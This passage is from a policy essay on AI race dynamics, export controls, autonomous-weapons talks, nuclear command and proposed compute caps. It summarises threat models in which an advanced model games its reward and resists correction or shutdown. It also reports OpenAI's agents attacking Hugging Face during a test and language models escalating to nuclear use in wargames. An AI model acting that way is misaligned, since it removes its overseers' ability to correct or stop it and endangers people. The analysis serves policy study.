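Even so, the controls' effect is hard to judge, because supporters can credit the controls when Chinese models fall behind and blame smuggling and distillation when the models catch up. A clearer test would be whether the gap between American and Chinese models widens once Chinese laboratories can no longer use American chips abroad.

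### Beijing's case for self-reliance

China's leaders conclude from the same facts that a country whose rival can cut off its supply of chips should make its own. In April 2025, Xi Jinping told the Communist Party's Politburo that China should be self-reliant in AI and master core technologies such as high-end chips, according to the state news agency Xinhua. Critics of export controls worry that the controls strengthen this resolve. Anthropic replies that China's big industrial programmes for chips began years before the controls and have not yet closed the gap.

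In public, Beijing presents itself as opposed to a race. A Foreign Ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, answered Trump in September by warning against "malicious competition" and calling for open and inclusive development, according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump claims 'sick conspiracy' on AI benefits China, touts US regulatory power*. The state-backed Global Times called Amodei's slowdown plan a "Cold War playbook". It also argued that shutting China out of global AI research would raise the risk of somebody losing control of the technology.

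China also restricts exports of its own. In August 2020 its government added some AI techniques, such as personalised content recommendation, to its catalogue of restricted exports, so companies need a licence to transfer them abroad. In April 2025 it began requiring licences to export seven rare-earth elements, some of which are used in the strong magnets in electric motors.

Chinese planners can accept every step of the American argument except the superiority of democracy. They too can say that AI will decide national power and that the other side won't stop. Each new round of controls gives both governments more evidence for this argument.

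### Would the leader slow down?

A lead makes AI safer only if the leader gives up some of it. A country twelve months ahead can spend three months on testing and still be nine months ahead. If it spends none, its models are no better tested than they would be in a close race, and they arrive just as soon.

Trump has not said that he would use any of the lead to slow down, but Amodei has. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) argues that an extra year or two of alignment work before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of disaster. He wants outside evaluators inside every frontier company, then limits on the pace of progress agreed among companies in democracies, and then an attempt at coordination with China. But he rejects any slowdown that would let China overtake, and he wants tighter chip controls, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's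 3 steps to pace AI development* explains. A leader can stop to test its models at less risk if those controls leave its pursuer short of chips.

The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* doubts that this would work. It cites a mathematical model from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute in which two rivals each decide whether to race or pause. The outcome depends on the gap between them, the size of the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control, and how sure they are that the prize exists. Under some conditions, the leader pauses and the laggard races to catch up. The article says Amodei's plan assumes this situation, and that in the model the laggard stops racing only if it becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, regardless of its chip supply. Amodei could answer that a chip shortage doesn't have to change what the laggard wants if it limits how fast the laggard can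 go.

Anthropic has made a small start on its own. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei announced that the company had delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. The company also bars a new frontier model from helping to build later ones for its first 14 days, except in safety work. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial", because American laboratories are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. On those figures, the delay is between an eighth and a quarter of the American lead.

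A bigger obstacle is that, as Amodei says in the same passage, the leading American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. A company that used a year's lead over China to pause for a year would therefore fall behind its American competitors long before it fell behind a Chinese one. Google alone released four models between mid-October and 18 November. Amodei also concedes that being ahead "accelerates the field", although he thinks a leader can pull others towards better safety practices. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi calls this a bad bargain if Anthropic's own practices are inadequate, as he believes they are, because its example also encourages others to race towards superintelligence.

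So the American companies would have to slow down together. Amodei says some forms of coordination between them are legally difficult without government support, and he wants Congress to make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor. The Trump administration distrusts such requests. Vance said that companies begging the government to regulate them felt like "a bit of a Trojan horse". The New Republic's *Trump and JD Vance Completely Shut Down Calls for AI Guardrails* takes this to mean that the large firms may be seeking an advantage over smaller ones.

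## The case for banning particular weapons and military uses

A country can try to lead the world in AI and still agree not to use it in certain ways in war. On this basis, humanitarian organisations want to prohibit or restrict particular weapons according to what those weapons do. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, made a similar distinction in November 2026. He said the United States "must stay ahead" of China, but that keeping a human involved in major military operations had nothing to do with competition, as Frudd (2026) reports in *Bessent*. His government nevertheless opposes a binding treaty on autonomous weapons.

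### What the Red Cross would prohibit

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which helps victims of war and promotes the law that protects them, has a fairly detailed proposal on autonomous weapons. Its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) starts from how these weapons work. Once someone switches the weapon on, its sensors measure things such as heat, shape, speed or radio signals, and it strikes when the readings match a "target profile", a stored description of a type of target. The user therefore chooses the type of target, but not the specific target or the exact time and place of the strike. None of this requires AI, and by this definition a landmine that explodes under a certain weight is a crude autonomous weapon.

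The ICRC proposes banning autonomous weapons whose effects people can't sufficiently understand, predict or explain, and any that target people directly. Other autonomous weapons would remain legal, with limits on their targets, the area they cover, how long they stay active and how many strikes they make. Armies could use them only where no civilians or civilian objects are present, and a human supervisor would have to be able to intervene and switch them off.

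The ICRC bases this mainly on existing international humanitarian law, the rules on how people may fight. The principle of distinction requires attackers to tell combatants from civilians, and military objects from civilian ones. Lawyers call a missile or a tank a military objective by nature, and it will still be one an hour later. A civilian bus is a military objective only while it carries troops. People's status can change even faster. A soldier who is wounded or surrenders gains protection at once, and a civilian loses it only while taking a direct part in the fighting. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which a weapon triggered by the presence of people would not run a significant risk of breaking these rules.

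Proportionality forbids attacks whose expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with their military advantage. An officer who orders a strike on one building can make that comparison for that building, but if the officer activates an autonomous weapon that may strike anything matching its target profile for the next three hours, the officer has to judge every possible strike in advance. The ICRC thinks this is feasible only if strict limits keep the number of possibilities small. For the same reason, it objects to weapons that keep learning after activation. It says that using a system whose output nobody can explain is like firing blind.

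Another argument for bans is that some weapons make it hard to hold anyone accountable for an attack. Humans remain legally responsible whatever equipment they use. But if a commander could not have foreseen a strike, a court will struggle to find the commander at fault, and the programmer and manufacturer can each blame someone else. In an August 2026 joint appeal published by the ICRC, UN Secretary-General António Guterres and ICRC President Mirjana Spoljaric warned that without new rules accountability would become "increasingly elusive".

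### Three weapons under the proposal

A warship's automatic missile defence counts as an autonomous weapon but would stay legal. It targets missiles, which are military by nature, few civilians are usually near a warship at sea, and a sailor can cancel an engagement. The ICRC notes that armed forces already use most autonomous weapons in roughly this way. A treaty would mostly make current practice obligatory for such systems. A captain who left the system on automatic beneath a busy airline route would probably violate the treaty.

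A loitering munition that hunts radars is a harder case. It circles over an area until it detects a radar signal that matches its profile, then dives on the source. A military radar is a legitimate target by nature, so this weapon also falls in the restricted tier. Whether the ICRC's limits would allow its use depends on where and for how long it flies. They would allow half an hour over a stretch of desert, where an officer can reasonably know what it might hit, but not six hours over a city, where a mobile radar could park beside a block of flats and nobody would be weighing the harm when the munition dived. They would also require some way to call the munition off or make it destroy itself.

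Some drones can finish an attack after losing their radio link. Suppose a pilot locks a drone on to a particular tank, and jamming cuts the connection for the last few hundred metres. The ICRC doesn't count this as an autonomous weapon, because a human chose the target and the software only follows it. If the tank disappears behind trees and the drone looks for another vehicle of the same type, it has begun selecting targets, and the restrictions apply. If it looks for people instead, it is in the prohibited tier.

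The same airframe could do all three with different software, which makes the drone the most difficult of these cases for a treaty, regardless of whether anyone could inspect the code. It is also the weapon that armies are buying in the largest numbers.

The proposed prohibition on targeting people depends on what triggers a weapon, not on who it kills. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) would apply it to weapons set off by a person's "presence, proximity or contact", or whose target profile represents people. It would not cover a munition that recognises tanks, even if the munition killed the crew inside.

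States still have time to adopt this rule before the practice it would ban becomes widespread. Al-Monitor (2026) reported in August that experts knew of no confirmed case of a fully autonomous weapon directly targeting humans. Campaigners who say that "killer robots" are already in use can also be right, since the term also covers autonomous drones that attack vehicles. The ICRC cites the 1995 ban on blinding lasers, which states adopted before the weapons were widely used, as evidence that early bans can work.

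### The Geneva talks of 2026

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as mines, incendiaries and blinding lasers. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so any of them can block a new protocol.

By the summer of 2026 a group of government experts had a draft that contained much of what the ICRC wanted. It would have prohibited autonomous weapons whose effects users can't anticipate and limit as the law requires, and it set out measures for testing and for human judgement and control. But it did not ban targeting people, and the group had dropped an earlier clause limiting targets to military objectives by nature. The ICRC still thought the draft was good enough to start negotiations.

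The experts adopted their final report by consensus in early September. By then it was "significantly watered down", according to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026). The Ukrainian news site РБК-Україна reports in *Росія не зняла заперечень* that American and Russian delegates had spent about 15 hours amending the text and removed a requirement that a person check military targets identified by AI before a strike.

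On 29 October the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, passed a resolution urging states to negotiate rules. It received 163 votes in favour. The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against, and nine countries abstained, including China, Iran and Saudi Arabia, according to Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"*. China says it favours a binding agreement once conditions are ripe, a position that Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations calls deliberately ambiguous.

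The convention's Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that it start negotiations, with the aim of agreeing binding rules within a year. In October, the United States had suggested a five-year process leading to a non-binding document. Around 100 countries supported binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Cyprus Mail's *Countries agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* (2026).

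The three opponents behaved differently. Russia objected to the rules of procedure, which forced the chair to cancel some formal meetings, and delegates then argued overnight about a few words. *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici”. Rusia a blocat la ONU tratatul*, from the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3, relays what diplomats told The Guardian: that Russia obstructed the talks on purpose, while the American delegation looked for a statement everyone could accept. Israel was less involved in the procedural fight, but ABC Color's *CICR lamenta falta de consenso para negociar acuerdo vinculante de armas autónomas* (2026) names it, along with Russia and the United States, as a main source of resistance to a binding text.

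The same Guardian reporting also lists Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey among the countries that preferred a non-binding agreement. But it describes European and NATO states in general as supporting a new protocol or willing to consider one, so some of these governments may have been less decided than either description suggests. France, for example, had joined about 50 countries in October in saying that human control over the use of force was urgent.

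The conference ended in a compromise early on Saturday, 21 November. Its Swiss president, Julien Thöni, told reporters that some delegations had refused to accept the word "negotiate". States instead agreed to "elaborate" an accord by 2028, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026), though Yeni Şafak, drawing on the Swiss broadcaster RTS, gives the new word as "develop". The text does not commit any state to a treaty. The expert group will work on an instrument for two years and then recommend whether it should be legally binding.

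The group can now write the text of an instrument. Its previous mandate was to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" (United Nations, 2025), which others might later have turned into a text. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, told reporters that the path to a binding agreement was "still open", according to Anews. The ICRC called the outcome a missed opportunity. Both descriptions are fair, because the group has a stronger mandate but still works by consensus, so Russia or the United States could again refuse in 2028 whatever the others have agreed.

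### A treaty made elsewhere

Supporters of a ban could get round the consensus rule by negotiating outside the convention. Willing governments have written their own treaties before, most recently on cluster munitions in 2008. Supporters could also negotiate through the General Assembly, where no state has a veto, as Stop Killer Robots noted in *2023 CCW falls short of the UN Secretary-General and ICRC calls* (2023). Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch says states can agree a treaty in as little as 15 months. The Geneva convention has produced no new law regulating a weapon in 30 years.

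A treaty banning autonomous weapons would not stop the programmes of the United States, Russia and Israel if they stayed out, but it could still bind the countries that buy weapons from them. It could also make manufacturers more reluctant to develop weapons that most of the world's governments can't legally buy. Diplomats objected in 2021 that a ban does little good if the dozens of countries that sign it make no autonomous weapons and the countries that make them stay out, according to Anews' *No clear mandate for negotiations on outlawing killer robots* (2021). Much would depend on countries between these two groups, such as Ukraine, which develops autonomous drones under wartime pressure but was among the countries that expressed support for a new protocol or openness to one.

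The two routes also produce different texts. Inside the convention, supporters of a ban have to weaken their wording until Russia and the United States accept it. Outside it, they could restore the prohibition on targeting people, but the countries whose armies it most concerns would not join. For now, supporters could keep attending the Geneva talks while drafting their own treaty.

### The case against a ban

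Some delegations in Geneva argued that existing humanitarian law is enough. Nobody in the talks seriously disputes that it already applies to autonomous weapons. The ICRC itself thinks that current law forbids weapons whose effects nobody can predict, because such weapons are indiscriminate. For that half of the first tier, a treaty would mostly restate the law more clearly. The ICRC replies in *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) that clear rules would spare developers expensive redesigns and give different countries the same standard. The objection is weaker against the ban on targeting people, because that ban goes beyond what the law now expressly says, and its opponents have to defend the weapons themselves.

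One defence of autonomous weapons is that they could spare civilians, as Albert says other military AI could. Al Arabiya's *UN talks adjourn without deal to regulate killer robots* (2021) mentions that Washington has pointed to benefits such as precision. Palmer Luckey, the founder of the American weapons company Anduril, argues that there is no moral high ground in using a landmine that can't tell a school bus from a Russian tank when a smarter weapon could.

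Luckey is right about that comparison, and the ICRC would largely agree with him. It counts mines as autonomous weapons and supports the existing ban on anti-personnel mines. A weapon that recognises tanks and ignores buses would also meet the ICRC's conditions for the second tier more easily than a mine that responds to weight alone. The disagreement is about targeting people. A tank can be told from a bus by its shape, but telling a fighter from a man who has just given up depends on what he is doing and what he intends, which better image recognition can only partly determine.

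The ICRC adds that in today's most technologically advanced wars it has seen "widespread and indiscriminate devastation" rather than better outcomes for civilians. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because most of the weapons in those wars were not autonomous, and across a whole war, commanders' choices about what to bomb matter more than how accurately each weapon aims. But those who expect autonomy to save lives also have little evidence from the battlefield.

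Another limitation is that the ICRC's paper does not cover software that recommends targets to a human, since such software is not an autonomous weapon. Israel and the United States used AI systems to help find targets for tens of thousands of strikes in the wars in Gaza and Iran, Antena 3 reports. An army could obey the whole two-tier proposal and still have officers approve a machine's suggestions mechanically, as Albert fears. The clause that the American and Russian delegates removed in September was one of the few that addressed this risk.

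Sceptics of a ban also say that nobody can define the weapons it would prohibit. Autonomy comes in degrees, and a definition broad enough to include landmines and ship defences covers weapons that militaries have used for decades. The ICRC avoids part of this difficulty by defining the weapons by two functions, selecting a target and applying force to it, regardless of how sophisticated the software is. The experts in Geneva also agreed on a description of the weapons in their report. Hard cases remain, such as the drone that loses its link and searches again. Lawyers deal with hard cases in most areas of law, but in few of those areas can a software update change overnight how the law applies to a product.

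American policy shows how a government can control autonomous weapons without banning them. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 prohibits no category of autonomous weapon. Under the 2023 version, senior officials must approve most new types before development and again before the armed forces use them. Systems that defend ships and bases against incoming attacks under human supervision are exempt from this review. These controls resemble the ICRC's second tier in treating missile defence more leniently. But the Pentagon can rewrite its own directive. In September 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones. Senator Mark Kelly had introduced two bills in June to preserve human accountability and judgement in law, but Congress has not passed either.

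### Human control of nuclear launch

The narrowest ban with serious support would keep AI from deciding to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", in the White House's words. China's official summary made the same point, according to Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*. This was the two governments' first joint statement about AI and nuclear weapons.

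The parties give up very little by making this commitment. A president gains nothing by giving an AI system the power to start a nuclear war, so neither side has to rely much on trust that the other will keep the promise. But the commitment is a statement, not a treaty, and it doesn't cover the software that warns of an attack or advises on a response. If an AI system reports incoming missiles and recommends retaliation, a president with ten minutes to respond still makes the decision, but almost everything the president knows about the attack may come from that system.

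Nuclear powers have resisted attempts to go further. In late 2025, most states in the General Assembly voted for a resolution on the risks of building AI into nuclear command and control, but the United States and Russia were among the few that voted against it.

Donald Trump and Xi returned to the subject in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, while the Geneva talks were under way. Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by "SI" (short for superintelligence, the administration's name for AI in general) and that SI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". This goes well beyond nuclear weapons, but "major" could mean almost anything. The Chinese account was vaguer. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes Xinhua's report that Xi spoke of ensuring that AI "remains under human control". In Geneva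 that week, American diplomats mentioned the leaders' discussion but still declined to support a binding treaty.

Russia was not part of the 2024 statement. But Mint's *Trump, Xi and Putin revive Reagan-Gorbachev nuclear pledge* reports that Russia joined the United States and China in Shenzhen in declaring that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", and that all three promised talks on reducing nuclear risks, without a timetable. Those talks would be a natural place to ask Russia for the same commitment on human control.

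*AI Arms and Influence* (2026), by Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, gives some reason to worry about AI advice as well as AI decisions. Payne had three language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in invented crises. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted what its opponent would do, and chose a public signal and an action, which did not have to match. The actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

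In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield. No model ever surrendered or met its opponent's demands, however badly it was losing. GPT-5.2 was restrained in games with no fixed end but escalated sharply as the deadline approached in games that had one.

The study included only 21 games, and newer models have replaced all three that played. The models also had only Payne's descriptions of invented countries to go on, and may have treated the crisis as a contest to win because no one would die. The 95% figure is therefore not an estimate of what an AI system would do with real missiles. The effect of deadlines matters more for policy. A model that behaved cautiously in untimed tests could give very different advice in the few minutes after a missile warning, and promising that a human will make the final decision would not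 prevent that.

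## The case for an international limit on the most capable AI

Supporters of an international limit want to restrict the training of the most capable AI models. They expect superintelligence to be dangerous no matter who builds it or why, so they think a rule that applies only once a system is in use would come too late. Rules for how armies use AI, for example, would leave laboratories free to train ever more capable models.

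### Three dangers in a race

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that a race to superintelligence could go wrong in three ways. The simplest is that a country could start a race and lose it. At most one side can win, and it might not be the United States.

The race could also cause a war. AI capabilities are harder to measure than numbers of planes and missiles, so two governments could each conclude that they would win. A government that expected to fall behind permanently might attack before that happened. Rendall and colleagues see reasons to doubt that China or the United States would do so, since both have nuclear weapons and neither would lightly risk nuclear war to stop research that looks harmless. They think an attack would be more likely if one side's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. They also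 worry about Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even from a superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues reply that leaders who wrongly feared a first strike might still act on that fear in a crisis.

The third danger is that nobody controls the resulting system. Developers train a model partly by rewarding behaviour they want, so they can see what it does but learn little about why. The model may find unintended ways to earn the reward, or behave differently outside the conditions it was trained in. Gaining resources and avoiding shutdown would help it achieve whatever goal it ends up with, so a system much cleverer than its makers could resist correction without any malice towards them.

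Rendall and colleagues argue that a race makes this more likely because developing AI is quicker without regard for safety, and rivals keep secrets and have less time for alignment research. One careless developer could be enough. They cite a 2020 count of 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, several run by people who dismissed safety concerns.

A government can hope to escape the first danger by winning the race and the second by deterring an attack, but winning does not protect it from the third.

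### When the winner loses too

The prisoner's dilemma described earlier can be adapted to include the third danger, though Rendall and colleagues don't put this into a payoff table. Suppose that if either side races, there is a 10% chance that everyone loses control of AI, an outcome worth −20 to both. Otherwise the old payoffs apply. The value to A of racing alone then falls from 5 to 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 20, or 2.5.

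| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | −2, 2.5 |
| **A races** | 2.5, −2 | −1.1, −1.1 |

If B holds back, A now does better by holding back too, for a payoff of 3 rather than 2.5. With these payoffs, this is true whenever the chance of disaster exceeds 8%. But if B races, A still does better by racing, since a country that holds back alone runs the same 10% risk and also comes second. This makes the game a stag hunt, in which A should hold back only if it thinks B is at least 64% likely to do the same. That is why supporters of a limit care so much about verification.

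The result changes again if a second racer adds to the danger. Suppose that two rivals rush because of each other, and this raises the chance of disaster from 10% to 20%. If B races, joining is then worth −3.2 to A, and staying out is worth −2. A now does better by holding back, whatever B does. With these numbers, that is true whenever the second racer pushes the risk above about 14%. The case for one country stopping alone therefore depends heavily on how much competition makes racers less careful.

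A government's fear of coming second makes it less willing to hold back. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and expect some officials to accept a double-digit risk of losing control rather than fall behind. If A rates second place at −15 instead of 0, it has to be about 97% sure that B will hold back before doing the same makes sense. All these numbers are invented, but they suggest that persuading leaders of the danger would not be enough if they also believed that the winner takes everything.

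### What the proposals would forbid

Campaigners have been drafting limits since at least 2023, when *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* proposed a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development, with provisions borrowed from the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. In September 2025 the Global Call for AI Red Lines asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things AI must never do or be used for, such as controlling nuclear weapons or copying itself without permission. Governments will almost certainly miss that deadline. Under this proposal, a very capable model would remain legal as long as it stayed within the lines.

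The Statement on Superintelligence followed in October 2025, and tens of thousands of people signed it. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, to be lifted only once most scientists agree that developers can build it "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports the work. It sets no technical limit and doesn't specify who would decide whether scientists agreed.

A month later, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) drafted a full treaty with commentary, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, to work out what such a prohibition would require. They would have preferred to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training, so they limited compute instead. The last column below is calculated from the speed they give for Nvidia's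 H100 chip.

| Training run | Rule in the draft | Time on 16 H100 chips at full speed |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP | No approval or monitoring | Up to a week |
| 10<sup>22</sup> to 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Advance approval and monitoring | A week to two years |
| Above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Prohibited | More than two years |
| Further training of an existing model above 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP | Prohibited | More than ten weeks |

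The largest cluster anyone could keep outside monitored buildings would be 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Countries would have 120 days to move every larger cluster into declared facilities. The limits on cluster size and training compute support each other. Ten thousand chips could finish a run of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in little more than a day, while 16 hidden chips would need years, so inspectors would watch the places where the faster run is possible. The limit on retraining an old model, in the last row, is a weaker point because someone with 16 chips could exceed it within a few months.

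The cap is low enough that it would prohibit the Chinese company DeepSeek from repeating the training run for its V3 model, which was near the state of the art in mid-2025. That run used about 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. Scher and colleagues wanted a safety margin because nobody knows what scale is dangerous and training methods keep improving.

Scher and colleagues would also restrict research, because improved methods reduce the compute needed to train a model. They use an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls to a third of its previous level each year. At that rate, a model that needs 16 chips today would need fewer than two in two years, and inspectors can't monitor every gaming computer. The draft would therefore prohibit research that makes general-purpose AI more capable, and would allow monitored training runs to use only methods on an approved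 list. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is "normally a bad idea", but estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the research they would prohibit.

The United States and China would run the system through a council on which each has a veto, and inspectors from both countries would have to approve each monitored run in writing. Countries that refused to join would lose access to AI chips. If a state tried to build superintelligence anyway, members would start with diplomacy and sanctions and could then disrupt the project by other means. The plan depends on inspectors being able to find hidden chips and on governments carrying out their threats.

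Scher and colleagues thought the plan would work "if implemented today", meaning late 2025. They also warned that once a model could automate much of AI research, limits on training would no longer be enough, and governments would have to control how people run models as well. In September 2026 Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was getting better at building its successors. A treaty signed now would probably have to be more intrusive than the one MIRI drafted.

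Rendall and colleagues accept the danger but doubt that a cap would last, because better algorithms would eventually let people build superintelligence on ordinary hardware. They think rivals could more easily agree to share safety research. No country gains if its rival loses control of a superintelligence, and during the Cold War the United States gave the Soviet Union information about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Countries would give up much less by sharing research than by halting development, and one country could start alone. But sharing helps only if researchers find something worth sharing before somebody builds the dangerous system, and a cap is meant to give them time to find it.

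### Calls to slow down in September 2026

Companies have a version of the same problem. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, said in February 2026 that he believed the head of every major AI company "wants to disarm" but can't do so "unilaterally", because investors would fire anyone who tried. He said some of them had told him this privately (*AI 'arms race' risks human extinction, warns top computing expert*, The Straits Times). Russell wanted governments to step in.

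Dario Amodei had been sceptical, arguing in *The Adolescence of Technology* in January that if companies in democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would keep going (Amodei, 2026). The attack on Hugging Face had helped to change his mind by 12 September, when he published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He thought that in 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents might be able to take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

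The essay is milder than many headlines suggested. Amodei says that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Companies would take enough time to make their models safe, and outside evaluators with employee-level access would confirm that the companies had done so. He compares these evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. In a November follow-up, Amodei called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", though he proposed legal speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own development. His plan and MIRI's are therefore competing proposals, though both are motivated by the fear of losing control of AI.

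Sam Altman agreed the same day and promised that OpenAI would admit independent evaluators too. According to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*, OpenAI had already paused training of GPT-6 Astra for just over two weeks, and its largest planned training run was reportedly on hold. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also supported a slower pace, although Google later released its four models in October and November.

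Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right". He later added that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, as Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports. Withholding capabilities is a much weaker commitment than slowing research. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, so delaying the model's release would not have prevented the attack.

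The UN General Assembly opened its annual debate ten days after Amodei's essay. *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026), a statement for the Future of Life Institute, summarizes the week. Finland and Norway led a group of 22 countries in declaring that people must keep control of AI. António Guterres asked for "responsible pacing", and Emmanuel Macron of France and Alexander Stubb of Finland called for stronger controls. Altman and Amodei told the Security Council that countries should cooperate and agree on common standards for testing models. Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. Aguirre, the institute's president, welcomed the calls but wanted governments to license frontier systems before companies develop them, and to halt work on AI that improves itself.

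Trump then met Xi Jinping in Washington. They agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Xi said AI should always remain under human control. Trump told reporters afterwards that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" because it led China by at least a year (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). Their November agreement in Shenzhen covered military uses of AI but did not limit how capable AI may become.

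The accord that Trump and AI companies signed on 29 September does not set a cap either. Six executives signed, including those of Google, Meta and Nvidia, while Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended without signing, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Trump called it "morally binding". Each company has to hire an outside auditor, but Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the text specifies no common auditor or testing method. A company could therefore comply with the accord by choosing a lenient auditor and an easy test.

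### Objections to a halt

A halt would lead to avoidable deaths if AI is as useful as its developers expect. Amodei thinks it could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and he writes that his father died of an illness that became curable a few years later. Scher and colleagues concede that their treaty would give up benefits. They would let people keep using existing models and would permit specialised systems for medicine or self-driving cars, in some cases above the cap. That would preserve some benefits, though perhaps not those Amodei expects from much more capable general systems. Even a modest chance of extinction would fairly easily justify a delay of a year or two, but MIRI's halt could last for decades. Scher and colleagues think a five-year halt might reduce the risk substantially but might also be too short.

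Other critics say the danger is too uncertain to justify such a limit. Fearon asks how anyone can usefully define something that, by hypothesis, nobody can yet conceive of. Rendall and colleagues answer that viruses were hard to conceive of before modern medicine and were dangerous anyway. In a 2023 survey, 38% of AI researchers gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction if AI came to outperform people at every task, while most put the chance lower. With the invented payoffs above, a 10% chance was enough to make restraint the best choice for a competitor whose rival also showed restraint, so a sceptic has to do more than show that disaster is unlikely.

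A more cautious sceptic might wait for clearer signs of danger before pausing. Scher and colleagues reply that nobody can tell in advance which training run will produce a dangerous model, and that chips will spread to more places in the meantime. But the same uncertainty would make it hard to know when to end a pause. They suggest waiting until alignment researchers have years of success and agree on which methods work, but a cautious government could always ask for another year. Amodei adds that a pause can come too early, and says that studying alignment on the models of 2023 would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. This objection is weaker now because researchers could use a pause to study the much more capable models that already exist.

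MIRI's treaty would also give the United States and China a great deal of power. They would decide who may train large models, and they would monitor researchers. Leo XIV objects to the idea that technical power confers a right to govern, yet the council's two founding seats would go to the countries that lead in AI. Scher and colleagues argue that the alternative is worse, because a private company that built a controllable superintelligence might leave one to ten people in control of it. To limit abuse, they would define the new powers narrowly and make their use transparent. Their argument is persuasive if superintelligence is close, but if it is fifty years away, the treaty would give the two governments control over advanced computing long before that was necessary.

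The last charge is that the leading companies would benefit. David Sacks was among those who questioned Amodei's motives, and Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, lists the theory that the essay was marketing ahead of Anthropic's stock-market listing. Alberto prefers to take Amodei at his word, but notes that Anthropic and OpenAI dominate the frontier. If everyone slowed down equally, these two would stay in front. Competition law exists partly to stop market leaders from making such arrangements, and Amodei has asked for exemptions from it. Altman says companies needn't wait for exemptions before tightening their own safeguards. Nadella supported outside audits but insisted that a handful of companies must not control the technology.

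This worry is fair when the leading companies design a slowdown for themselves. It is much less convincing as an objection to MIRI's treaty, which would forbid Anthropic and OpenAI from training any successor to their best models. Their lead would be worth less every year because competitors could keep finding better uses for the models everyone already had.

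## The case for deterrence and confidence-building

MIRI's treaty would restrain nobody until the United States and China agreed to it, and many security specialists don't expect that to happen soon. These specialists assume the two countries will keep competing, and they look for ways to prevent the competition from leading to war or to a reckless bid for superintelligence. Some would rely on threats, while others would give each side better information about the other so that neither attacks by mistake.

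### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

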